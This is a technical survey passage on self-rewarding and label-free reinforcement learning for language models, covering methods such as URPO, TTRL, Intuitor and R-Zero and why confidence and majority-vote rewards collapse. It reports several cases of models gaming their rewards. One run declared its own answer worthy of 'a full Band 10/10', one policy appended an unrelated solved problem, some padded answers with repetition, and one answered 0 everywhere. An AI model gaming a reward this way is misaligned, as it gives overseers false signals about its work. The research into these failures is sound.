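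Training a reward model on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. If the original human labels led it to score long answers higher, it will be most confident about the pairs with the largest difference in length. A filter that keeps only confident labels will select those pairs, and retraining on them will strengthen the bias. Raising the confidence threshold removes more of the uncertain labels but leaves the wrong labels that the model is confident about.

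A policy trained with DPO can also supply labels, because DPO's scores, τ × log(π/π_ref), amount to an implicit reward model. For example, an answer that training made four times as probable scores 1.4τ, and one that training made half as probable scores −0.7τ. A method called DICE ranks new answers from the policy by these scores, pairs the best with the worst, and runs DPO again on those pairs.

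DICE scores each answer using only its probabilities under two models, without a grading prompt or examples of grading. This implicit score comes entirely from the original preference labels and the way the model generalised from them, so it passes on their biases, including any preference for length. DICE therefore adjusts the scores for length and mixes the original human preference data back into training.

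A single model can thus judge its answers in at least two ways, either by following a grading prompt or through its implicit score. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that these internal judges often disagree, and describes training them to be more consistent. At least one judge must be wrong when they disagree about a pair of answers, but agreement is less conclusive evidence that both are right, because they share a model and much of their training.

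### Merging the policy and the reward model

Long before self-rewarding models, OpenAI tried to make the policy and the reward model share one network, hoping that the reward model would stay strong enough to resist exploitation. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that several attempts failed. There were at most 60,000 labels for the reward model but 2 million practice answers for the policy, so keeping the network good at both jobs meant repeating the labels until it overfitted them.

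Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, return to the idea with a model that gives its scores as text. They call the usual problem a "competence mismatch": the policy keeps improving, but the reward model that judges it doesn't. Their method trains one model with GRPO on three kinds of data at once:

- For maths and coding problems, an automatic check supplies the reward.
- For sets of answers that people or AI models have already ranked, the model scores the answers and earns more reward the closer its ranking is to the given one.
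- For open-ended instructions, the model writes eight answers and scores them together, and those scores become the rewards.

Only the second kind directly trains the model to judge. The reward there is Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of answers in the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / total pairs

If the correct order of three answers is A, B, C and the model scores them 8, 9 and 3, it gets one pair wrong and two right, for a reward of 1/3. The reward ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect one. For the first 100 steps, the model trains only on the checked problems and the ranked answers, so that it has some skill at judging before its own scores start to count.

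Lu and colleagues compared URPO with training the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, against a separate frozen reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, the base model scored 41.6. Training against the better of two frozen reward models raised the score to 42.2, and URPO raised it to 44.8. On AIME, an American school maths competition, the model trained with URPO scored 16.5% and the one trained against the frozen reward model scored 12.1%. That is a relative gain of 36%, but on the 60 problems from two years of the competition, it amounts to two to three more correct answers.

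With other starting models, URPO led on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 5.3 points for a version of Llama 3.1. In mathematics, it was about a point better with Llama and slightly worse with Qwen3. Training the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama was unstable and ended in collapse, so the researchers switched to this version, which other developers had already trained further on reasoning data.

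The most useful results come from leaving out one kind of data at a time and testing the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-7B base model) | 57.2 |
| Checked problems and open-ended instructions | 62.4 |
| Ranked answers only (the frozen reward model) | 83.6 |
| Ranked answers and open-ended instructions | 84.7 |
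| Ranked answers and checked problems | 85.2 |

Without ranked answers, the judge improved a little on the base model but was far worse than every judge that had learned from preferences. Lu and colleagues conclude that a base model can't develop reliable judgement from its own rewards alone, and their results support that for a model of this size.

The best scores in the paper's summary come from two different models. The one that scored 85.2 on RewardBench never trained on open-ended instructions, so it never rewarded its own answers, and it scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval 2, below the base model. The model trained on the full mixture had the best AlpacaEval 2 score, but the table gives no RewardBench score for it. These results show that training on ranked answers and checked problems can produce a good judge, but not that a model becomes a better judge by rewarding its own answers.

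Moonshot AI used a related approach for Kimi K2, a large open-weight model from 2025. On tasks without an automatic check, a critic drawn from the same model compared answers using written rubrics. During training, Moonshot kept updating this critic with the policy's answers to problems that a program could check. Learning to recognise correct work on those problems is meant to make the critic better at judging essays and advice too.

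URPO's results offer some support for that transfer. Adding checked problems to the ranked answers raised the score on RewardBench's difficult chat comparisons from 63.8 to 73.7, while the score on its reasoning comparisons fell from 86.8 to 84.9. But adding open-ended instructions instead brought nearly the same overall improvement, so the gain may not have come from the checked problems specifically. A program also can't check whether an essay is tactless or dull, so for those qualities the critic still depends on the rubrics and on whatever preference data it learned from.

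### Sixty runs without criteria

Every method so far gives the judge some standard, such as a list of principles or a set of human rankings. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) removes that standard. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts. Most were about the model itself, including questions on AI risk and its character, welfare and inner life, and others were moral dilemmas.

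After each answer, the model chose a reward from 0 to 9, with no guidance on what deserved a high one. In half of the 60 runs, the model was told that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. In the other half, it was only asked what reward it would give the answer. Training rewarded the rating itself only for being a valid number, so the model earned nothing directly for giving high ratings. But it already favored them when Zhong tested it before training. It gave a single number in 71 of 248 responses, and 42 of those were 9s.

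All 60 runs ended up somewhat different. Some models claimed human-like feelings, while others expressed bliss or love for the universe. One wrote like a Party loyalist, and another produced strings of hyphenated words. One hacked the reward in a more familiar way, by stating in its answer that the draft was complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China.

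The runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, so chance differences in sampling must have made the runs within each half diverge. This fits the way GRPO works. An answer that gets a 9 when the others get 8s becomes more probable, even if the difference is due to chance variation in the rating. Because the same model does the rating, its standards can shift along with its answers, and there is no outside standard to pull the runs back towards the same behaviour.

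Zhong calls the experiment "mostly a toy project" and didn't test how most of the design choices affected the results. The experiment can't show, for example, whether the missing criteria alone caused the drift or whether the small model and unusual prompts were also necessary. A larger model with a clear rubric might behave differently.

Before training, the model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many versions claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few said they were suffering. But many had also started to answer yes to almost any question, so Zhong repeated the analysis without the models that did this excessively. Zhong thinks a model of this size probably doesn't have morally important experiences, but adds that nobody understands the question well. What these models said about themselves is poor evidence either way, because the training could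 reward any claim the model rated highly.

### Is judging easier than answering?

The case for self-judging depends on a model being able to recognise a better answer more reliably than it can produce one. Its judgements then contain information that its typical answers don't, and training can use that information to improve the answers. There is much less to gain if the model judges no better than it answers.

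Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* reports large gains from self-judging, without reference solutions, on Countdown puzzles and on problems from the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 5, 7 and 10 and a target of 60, one solution is (5 + 7) × 10 ÷ 2. Finding it may mean searching through thousands of combinations, but checking it takes three arithmetic steps. Similarly, anyone can check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually much easier than finding it.

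Many questions have no such shortcut. To judge an answer about an obscure poet's birthplace, a model has to know where the poet was born, and if it knew that, it could have answered correctly itself. Judging a long proof can also require following every step, as DeepSeekMath-V2's 64 readings of each proof suggest. For essays and advice, there may be no procedure for checking, so the judge relies on taste.

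A model that can do a task may still be poor at judging answers to it. Lu and colleagues' base model solved 82.7% of GSM8K's problems but scored only 50.8 on RewardBench's reasoning comparisons, where guessing would score 50. The two tests use different questions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they are evidence against the idea that judging is always easier. Training on ranked answers raised the RewardBench reasoning score to 86.8. The base model may have had much of the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it when judging, which would explain why a modest amount of preference data helps so much.

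Models also tend to judge better when they are larger and when they can reason first. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons they wrote to measure helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Their largest models, when reasoning step by step, performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The weak judging in the experiments with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models may therefore be a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

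A self-judge doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful. If it chooses the better answer 60% of the time and its mistakes are random, the errors largely cancel out over many pairs and training still improves the model. That may be why meta-rewarding improved its model's answers even though GPT-4 agreed with the judge only slightly more often than chance.

A model's mistakes in judging answers are often related to its mistakes in writing them. If it has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will tend to write "Sydney" and then mark "Canberra" wrong. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* studies this problem in reasoning tasks and finds that a confidently wrong model gives its own errors too much reward. This happens partly because the rewards are noisy, but also because they depend too closely on the model's own predictions and because the model overrates wrong answers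 more than it underrates correct ones.

The gap between judging and answering can also shrink during training, even if it starts large. Each round uses the judge's knowledge to improve the answers, so more of the remaining errors are ones the judge can't detect. Yuan and colleagues expect their gains to level off in any realistic use, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* was an attempt to delay this. A developer can track the gap by keeping some problems with known answers out of training and, after each round, comparing how often the model answers correctly with how often it picks the correct answer when shown one correct and one incorrect attempt of its own. If the second rate falls towards 50%, the model's judgements are no longer useful for deciding which of its answers to reward.

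## How can confidence or agreement serve as a reward?

Agreement and confidence are simpler reward signals than self-judging, which asks a model for an explicit verdict on its answers. An answer gets an agreement reward if it matches the most common answer among several samples. It gets a confidence reward if, at each step of writing it, the model's probabilities were concentrated on a few possible next tokens. Neither signal requires an answer key, a grading prompt or examples of good judgement.

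### Scoring answers by majority vote

The majority-vote reward is a short rule:

reward = 1 if the final answer matches the most common final answer among N samples, and 0 otherwise

If a model answers a maths question eight times and gets 12, 12, 12, 15, 15, 9, 20 and 7, the most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label. The three samples that reached it get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0, which GRPO turns into weights of about +1.29 and −0.77. If the correct answer is 15, training makes the model less likely to give it, and the mistake can't be detected from the reward.

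Voting works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most samples are wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time will usually vote correctly if its wrong answers are spread over dozens of values. But if one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to choose it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this can happen on complex problems, and that a vote discards all information about the samples except the winning answer.

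A softer rule, called EMPO, keeps some of that information. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes how it groups answers by meaning and rewards each answer with its group's share of the samples. In the example above, each 12 would get 3/8, each 15 would get 2/8, and each of the others would get 1/8.

### Scoring answers by confidence

Confidence measures use the probabilities the model computes as it writes. Let pₜ(v) be the probability of token v at step t, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and T the length of the answer. Three common rewards are:

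- self-certainty = −1/(T × V) × the sum of log(V × pₜ(v)) over every step and every token in the vocabulary
- negative token entropy = 1/T × the sum of pₜ(v) × log pₜ(v) over every step and every token in the vocabulary
- sequence probability = p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T), where yₜ is the token the model actually wrote at step t

Self-certainty is the average KL divergence from a uniform distribution to the model's next-token distribution, so it is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the probabilities of some tokens approach zero. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. Negative entropy reaches its maximum of zero when one token has all the probability.

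These measures can rank the same answers differently. For example, a model with a vocabulary of four tokens might produce two answers, choosing the most probable token at every step. Answer A is two tokens long, and the four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 at both steps. Answer B is eight tokens long, and the probabilities are 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 at every step.

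| Measure | Answer A | Answer B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 1.29 | 0.90 | A |
| Negative token entropy | −0.77 | −0.59 | B |
| Sequence probability | 0.36 | 0.27 | A |
| Average log probability per token | −0.51 | −0.16 | B |

A is more confident by self-certainty because that measure weights every token in the vocabulary equally, and A gives two of the four tokens almost no probability. B is more confident by entropy because one token is clearly the most probable at each step. A has the higher sequence probability only because it is shorter, and averaging over the tokens reverses that ranking.

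When Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the log of the sequence probability in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the policy's answers quickly became very short and its accuracy fell. When they instead averaged the log probability over the tokens, the answers grew longer and longer, and performance also got worse.

### Training on test questions without their answers

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, the standard example of training on agreement. For each question, the policy writes 64 answers, and the most common one becomes the pseudo-label. GRPO then trains the policy on 32 of these answers, rewarding those that match the pseudo-label. The policy produces new labels after each update, so the labels can improve as it does.

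Zuo and colleagues trained models on the questions from one benchmark at a time, without the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain there is about eight more correct answers. Models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families also improved on most of the maths benchmarks, though usually by less, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

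After training, the average accuracy of a smaller Qwen model's individual answers on AMC, another maths competition, was more than 20 points higher than that of its original vote, so the policy hadn't just learned to repeat that vote. Training on one benchmark also improved results on the others.

It's surprising that this works on AIME, where the first votes were right on only 37% of questions. Zuo and colleagues explain that a wrong pseudo-label still gives most wrong answers the correct reward of 0. If the correct answer is 15 but the most common answer is 12, then 9, 20 and 7 still get 0. They calculate that 92% of individual rewards were correct at the start, mainly because the model's mistakes were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of the samples.

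That figure makes the signal look better than it is. Whenever the vote is wrong, training rewards only wrong answers and makes them more probable. A more convincing explanation is that the votes contained information that a typical answer didn't, since a vote was right 37% of the time and a single answer only about 13%.

Gains were much smaller on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the largest gain among the six main models was 4.9 points. The models may have learned less about these subjects. A popular mistake is also more likely to win the vote when wrong answers are spread over only three options.

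### Rewarding confidence instead

Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, replaces the reward in GRPO with self-certainty. In the main experiments, small Qwen2.5 models wrote seven solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH dataset. The researchers compared self-certainty with rewards based on the correct answers and on a vote, using the same settings for all three. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter model:

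| Reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| Correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% | 6.9% |
| Majority vote | 63.6% | 82.0% | 8.6% | 6.2% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% | 7.1% |

In mathematics, training with either label-free reward worked nearly as well as training with correct answers. The gain in coding is the most striking result, since the model trained only on maths problems. However, this gain vanished when the researchers weakened the KL penalty, and accuracy fell to 9.0%. In 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, rewarding self-certainty and rewarding correct answers produced nearly equal coding scores. Intuitor also raised the maths scores of a Llama model by 4 points and an OLMo model by 7.

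The reward in Intuitor is dynamic because the current policy computes it. Zhao and colleagues also tried computing self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model. After about 100 updates, the policy learned to end its answers with an unrelated problem it had already solved. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. It didn't happen in the same test when the current policy computed the reward, although confidence rewards can still fail in other ways.

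Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, connect confidence to voting. They note that a vote rewards a model for giving the same response repeatedly, and that the chance of two samples being identical is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible responses. If a model gives three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that chance is 0.38. At 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, it is about 0.82. Their method, reinforcement learning via self-confidence (RLSC), raises this number directly by giving each sampled response a weight in training:

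weight = probability of the whole response + α

The probability comes from a frozen copy of the model, and α is a small constant, such as 0.1, that makes training more stable. RLSC needs only 16 samples per question and doesn't have to separate the final answer from the reasoning.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on the AIME 2024 questions for just 10 or 20 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME and from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved in mathematics but fell from 19.2% to 15.8% on GPQA. Li and colleagues say the original model often failed to function properly in their evaluation, so the starting scores are a poor measure of what the models knew.

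It's also doubtful that confidence produced these gains. If a response has 500 tokens with a typical probability of 0.97 each, its total probability is about one in four million. An α of 0.1 is so much larger that it supplies nearly all the weight, so confident and unconfident responses count almost equally. The paper's pseudocode includes α. Comparing the full method with a version that weights responses by α alone would show whether the confidence term has any effect.

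### Letting the model write the questions

All three methods still need questions written by people. Some systems remove that input too by training one model to write questions and another to solve them. This moves them from L2 to L3 on Yang and colleagues' ladder of human input.

In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), both models start as copies of the same base model. Each round goes as follows:

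1. The question-writer proposes maths questions, and the frozen solver answers each one ten times.
2. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the question-writer earns the most when exactly half the answers match it.
3. GRPO trains the question-writer, with a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
4. The trained question-writer produces 8,000 new questions, and software keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label.
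5. The solver trains on these questions with the majority-vote reward.

If p is the share of answers that match the pseudo-label, a question's reward before the penalty is

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

Other systems reward medium difficulty with different formulas. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) gives a question a reward of 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bases the reward on the variance of the solver's results, p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that match the correct one. This variance is also greatest when half the answers match. The correct answer comes from a document that the solver can't see, so p measures success rather than agreement.

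| Answers that match the label, out of ten | R-Zero | Self-Questioning | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.28 |

Questions of medium difficulty are useful because GRPO learns nothing when every answer in a group gets the same reward. But when the labels come from a vote, choosing these questions also means choosing the ones where the vote is least reliable, since the solver may well be wrong if only half of its answers agree. Huang and colleagues checked 200 questions from each of three rounds against answers from GPT-4o, and found that the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o also makes mistakes.

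Even so, the solver's average over seven maths benchmarks rose from about 43% to between 49% and 50% with Qwen3-4B-Base (the paper's tables differ slightly). With an untrained question-writer it reached 45%, so training the question-writer accounted for most of the gain. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this training added only 1.6 points.

Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct only a prompt describing the topic, and it improved from 79.1% to 94.8% at three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. Rewarding the solver only for putting its answer in the right format produced scores of 82.6% and 55.3%. Most of the gain in multiplication therefore seems real, but better formatting could explain most of the gain in algebra. The scores are also somewhat inflated because each is the best that a run reached on the test questions in 100 steps.

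Training the question-writer made little difference in these experiments. When Chen and colleagues left it untrained, the solver still reached 93.4% and 56.3%. They had to adjust their prompts by hand to get usable questions, so people still influenced what the model practised.

A question can earn a full reward without teaching the solver anything. For example, the solver's answers may split evenly on whether a coin will land heads or tails. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) argues more generally that a sufficiently intelligent question-writer has several winning strategies that teach the solver nothing useful. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree, but they could also disagree about a coin toss. CPMobius, a system from He and colleagues, addresses the problem more directly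 by rewarding the question-writer according to how much the solver's performance changes.

### The case for trusting the model's confidence

Proponents argue that a pretrained model's confidence helps indicate whether it is right. Zhao and colleagues found that correct answers on MATH500 had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, and that the difference was clearest in the model trained with Intuitor. Similarly, TTRL's votes were right far more often than single answers, which suggests that agreement also helps indicate correctness. If the model already tends to be more confident when it is right, training on confidence can make its better answers more common without anyone identifying which ones they are.

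Confidence can also be measured for any prompt, including problems nobody has solved. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this could be useful if models become too capable for people to evaluate. But the evidence that confidence tracks correctness comes from questions with known answers, and it may not extend to much harder questions. TTRL's results give some reason to doubt that it does. When Zuo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Zhao and colleagues also report that Intuitor failed to improve a Llama base model whose accuracy started near zero.

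Confidence also gives more detailed feedback than a right-or-wrong reward. If all seven solutions to a problem are wrong, GRPO learns nothing from an answer key, but self-certainty still ranks them. This may be why Intuitor learned faster at first. After ten steps, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.1% on GSM8K when rewarded for self-certainty and 75.8% when rewarded for correct answers, although rewarding correct answers gave the higher score by the end of training.

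That early lead suggests training on confidence before correct answers rather than in place of them. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on self-certainty for one pass through the MATH problems, then on correct answers for a second. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% for two passes with correct answers. Averaging the two signals in a single pass didn't help. Huang and colleagues found that training with R-Zero and then on labelled problems beat training on labelled problems alone, by 2.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter model. For developers who already have some labels, these results are more useful than comparisons of confidence with labels.

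It's still hard to predict when confidence or agreement can be trusted. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there is no formal account of when self-generated labels are reliable, and proposes more caution on prompts where a different set of samples could easily have changed the majority answer.

### Why most tests use questions with short answers

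Majority voting requires software that can find the final answer in each response and tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy when the answer is a number or a multiple-choice option. But if a model writes eight poems for the same prompt, no two will match, so there is no majority answer. As He and colleagues point out, many general tasks have no suitable rule for comparing answers.

Confidence measures don't have this limitation, because a program can compute self-certainty for a poem as easily as for a sum. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) turns self-certainty into a reward by comparing responses, without extracting an answer. But that paper, like most of this research, is about reasoning, where researchers can check whether higher confidence led to more correct answers. To check whether it led to better poems or advice, they would need people's opinions,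 which brings back the preference labels these methods were supposed to avoid.

There is also less reason to expect confidence to indicate quality in open-ended writing. Different calculations can converge on the one right answer to a maths problem, but a request for a story has many good answers, and the most probable one is likely to be the most conventional. Rewarding the model's most predictable text could therefore encourage repetitive habits, like the "galactic" stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment. On questions where people disagree, agreement among samples shows the model's usual opinion, which may not be what a particular user wants.

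The best evidence for wider use is Intuitor's scores on AlpacaEval 2, a set of ordinary chatbot requests. Training on maths problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 4.5% to 12.8%, compared with 8.5% for training on correct answers. But this was a base model that had not learned to hold a conversation, so much of the gain could reflect better instruction-following. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already chat, improved only from 11.1% to 12.4%, while training on correct answers raised it to 13.6%. GPT-4.1 judged the responses, and none of the training prompts were open-ended.

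Huang and colleagues list creative writing and dialogue among the tasks that R-Zero can't yet handle. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the question-writer and solver. A judge makes voting possible again, because "which of these two essays is better?" has a short answer. A developer could ask the model this question many times and reward the essay it chooses most often. The vote would measure how consistently the model prefers one essay, but it wouldn't remove biases shared across the model's answers, such as a preference for long essays.

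EMPO groups answers by meaning, which could help with requests that have a few distinct good answers, such as a medical question with two reasonable treatments. It would still favour the treatment that the model mentions most often. Before using confidence or agreement as a reward for preferences, researchers would have to show that people prefer the answers a model is more confident about or gives more often. They could test this without any training by computing both signals for existing human-labelled pairs of answers and checking how often each signal picks the preferred answer after controlling for length.

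## Why do confidence and agreement rewards break down?

Training on confidence or agreement makes a model more likely to give the answers it already favours, an effect researchers call sharpening. Sharpening improves accuracy if the favoured answers are mostly right, and otherwise makes the model more certain of its mistakes. In most long experiments, accuracy rose for a while and then collapsed, even though the reward stayed high. But some models improved even when most of the votes they trained on were wrong, so sharpening can't be the whole explanation.

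### How the majority answer takes over

He and colleagues work out what majority voting does to the answers to a single question. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for the vote's rewards gives that answer a new probability of

p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.7. If the answer starts at 40% probability, three updates raise it to 64%, 83% and 93%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer gains probability just as quickly.

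The probability keeps growing only because He and colleagues measure the penalty from the latest policy in each round. If they measured it from the original policy throughout, as Ouyang and colleagues did, the majority answer would stay at 64%. A strong penalty with a fixed reference could therefore limit sharpening, but it would also limit the gains. In experiments, a penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. This is consistent with the formula, which allows the majority answer to reach almost 100% at β = 0.005 even with a fixed reference.

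He et al. prove that the majority answer's probability converges to 100%, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that every update raises its probability. The proof in their appendix also requires each update to cover at least some minimum fraction of the distance to the best policy for that round, because the increases could otherwise shrink and the probability level off below 100%.

According to the theorem, training with one gradient step per round also shrinks the gap to 100% by a factor of e^(−1/β) each round. But the appendix shows that this rate is exact only for full updates. If each step covers a fraction η of the distance to the full update, the gap eventually shrinks by a factor of about 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)) per round. With β = 1, each full update eventually removes about 63% of the remaining gap, while a step that covers a tenth of the distance removes about 6%. Under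 these assumptions, single-step training still approaches the same limit, but much more slowly.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training separately on four maths problems, with 1,024 samples per step. The most common answer to each problem started with 7% to 15% of the samples, stayed the most common throughout, and reached at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Votes are less stable with the eight samples they normally used. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two causes of wrong votes: the model's most probable answer may be wrong, or a small sample may happen to favour a different answer.

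The theory is less complete for confidence rewards. He et al. sketch a similar argument for several of them, including sequence probability, but say that self-certainty needs a separate analysis.

### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. On three sets of competition problems, training with majority votes at first worked as well as training with the true answers, or better. Accuracy then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

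They varied the sampling temperature, the number of samples, the KL penalty and the number of updates per batch of samples. Even when they combined the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. Training collapsed sooner when they drew more samples per question. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 steps with 16, but lasted a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A larger sample more reliably identifies the answer the model gives most often, which may speed up sharpening.

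He and colleagues compared five rewards and found three patterns of failure:

- **Gradual decline:** Majority voting and self-certainty lost accuracy slowly and didn't collapse within one pass through the data.
- **Very short answers:** Rewarding sequence probability made the policy write less and less, as Zhao and colleagues had also found.
- **Repetition:** Negative token entropy and average log probability are averages over tokens, so the policy could raise them by padding its answers with predictable, repeated text.

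He and colleagues suggest that adjusting for length would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. But average log probability already adjusts for length, and it led to repetition instead.

They also call collapse inevitable, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Self-certainty stayed stable in some of their one-pass runs, though it brought little improvement. The experiments cover mathematics and fairly small models, so they don't establish how long a much larger model could train before collapsing.

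To look at sharpening more closely, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 problems. They used average log probability as the reward, so these runs don't test voting. They then checked the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable next token. In 22 runs, training mainly made the model more confident and didn't change whether this answer was correct. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct.

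### Why some models last longer

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on maths and science problems. With 1,024 training problems, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pretraining in mathematics, stayed stable under majority voting. The others either failed to improve or improved briefly and then got worse.

Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. The maths-specialised model lasted about 200 steps on maths problems before collapsing. In He and colleagues' experiments, however, self-certainty was one of the slowest rewards to fail, so the safest reward for one model may be a poor choice for another.

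Training Qwen2.5-3B with majority voting as the reward improved its science scores for a while, but they collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model could still work out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. On a problem about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. These answers received the full reward because all the model's samples agreed.

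It's unlikely that 0 was the original majority answer to both questions. The theorem by He and colleagues describes a model that becomes more certain of its initial answer to each question, but this model seems to have learned to give a single answer that was rewarded on every question. Training can produce this behavior because the model uses the same parameters for all questions.

Rahman and colleagues think that models fail when their reasoning doesn't support their answers. In runs that rewarded correct answers, a Llama model quickly learned to get eight maths problems right, but its reasoning justified those answers much less often than Qwen's did. OpenAI's o3 rated the reasoning, and its ratings matched those of two other models fairly well. Less of what Llama learned carried over to new problems, and a lack of variety doesn't explain this, because its responses were more varied than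 Qwen's.

To test this explanation, Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems with full reasoning. Majority voting then improved the model's scores, and the gains were larger when it had also been pretrained on an extra 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning didn't produce these gains. This is good evidence that earlier training affects whether voting works. But the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer, so this approach still relied on known answers at an earlier stage.

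### When wrong votes do little harm

TTRL can make a model more accurate than its original majority votes, which shouldn't happen if training always settled on the first majority answer. In one of He and colleagues' runs, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 68.1% of competition problems correctly after training, while a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model was correct on only 50.8%. So the majority answer must have changed on many problems, probably because of what the model learned from other problems.

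He et al. tried to test this directly. They picked six problems on which the highest-reward sample was usually wrong, trained the model on each one separately, and tested it on two others. The model's answers to both went from wrong to right. However, these were the two problems the model had learned to answer correctly in the single-problem runs, so they were unusually likely to benefit from sharpening.

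Training set size also matters. Majority voting remained stable for 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. In another run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the original model's vote was wrong. Nearly all the votes stayed wrong during training, but accuracy on two sets of competition problems improved.

They suggest that a small dataset changes the model's behaviour only locally. The policy trained on 32 problems moved 0.057 nats from its starting point, and the one trained on 512 moved about twice as far. A simpler explanation is that a small dataset soon stops providing a training signal. GRPO gives every sample a weight of zero once all the samples for a problem agree, and the run with 32 problems quickly reached near-complete agreement. The safe dataset size probably also depends on the model and the length of training, since Zuo and colleagues reported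 large gains from training on 500 problems.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, suggest why wrong votes can do so little harm. Each question in a batch contributes a gradient, the direction in which it would change the model's parameters, and training adds the gradients. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore hardly affects the model's output on its own question, and it matters mainly if many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

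Their formula compares the misdirected part of an update with the update that the true answers would produce:

R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

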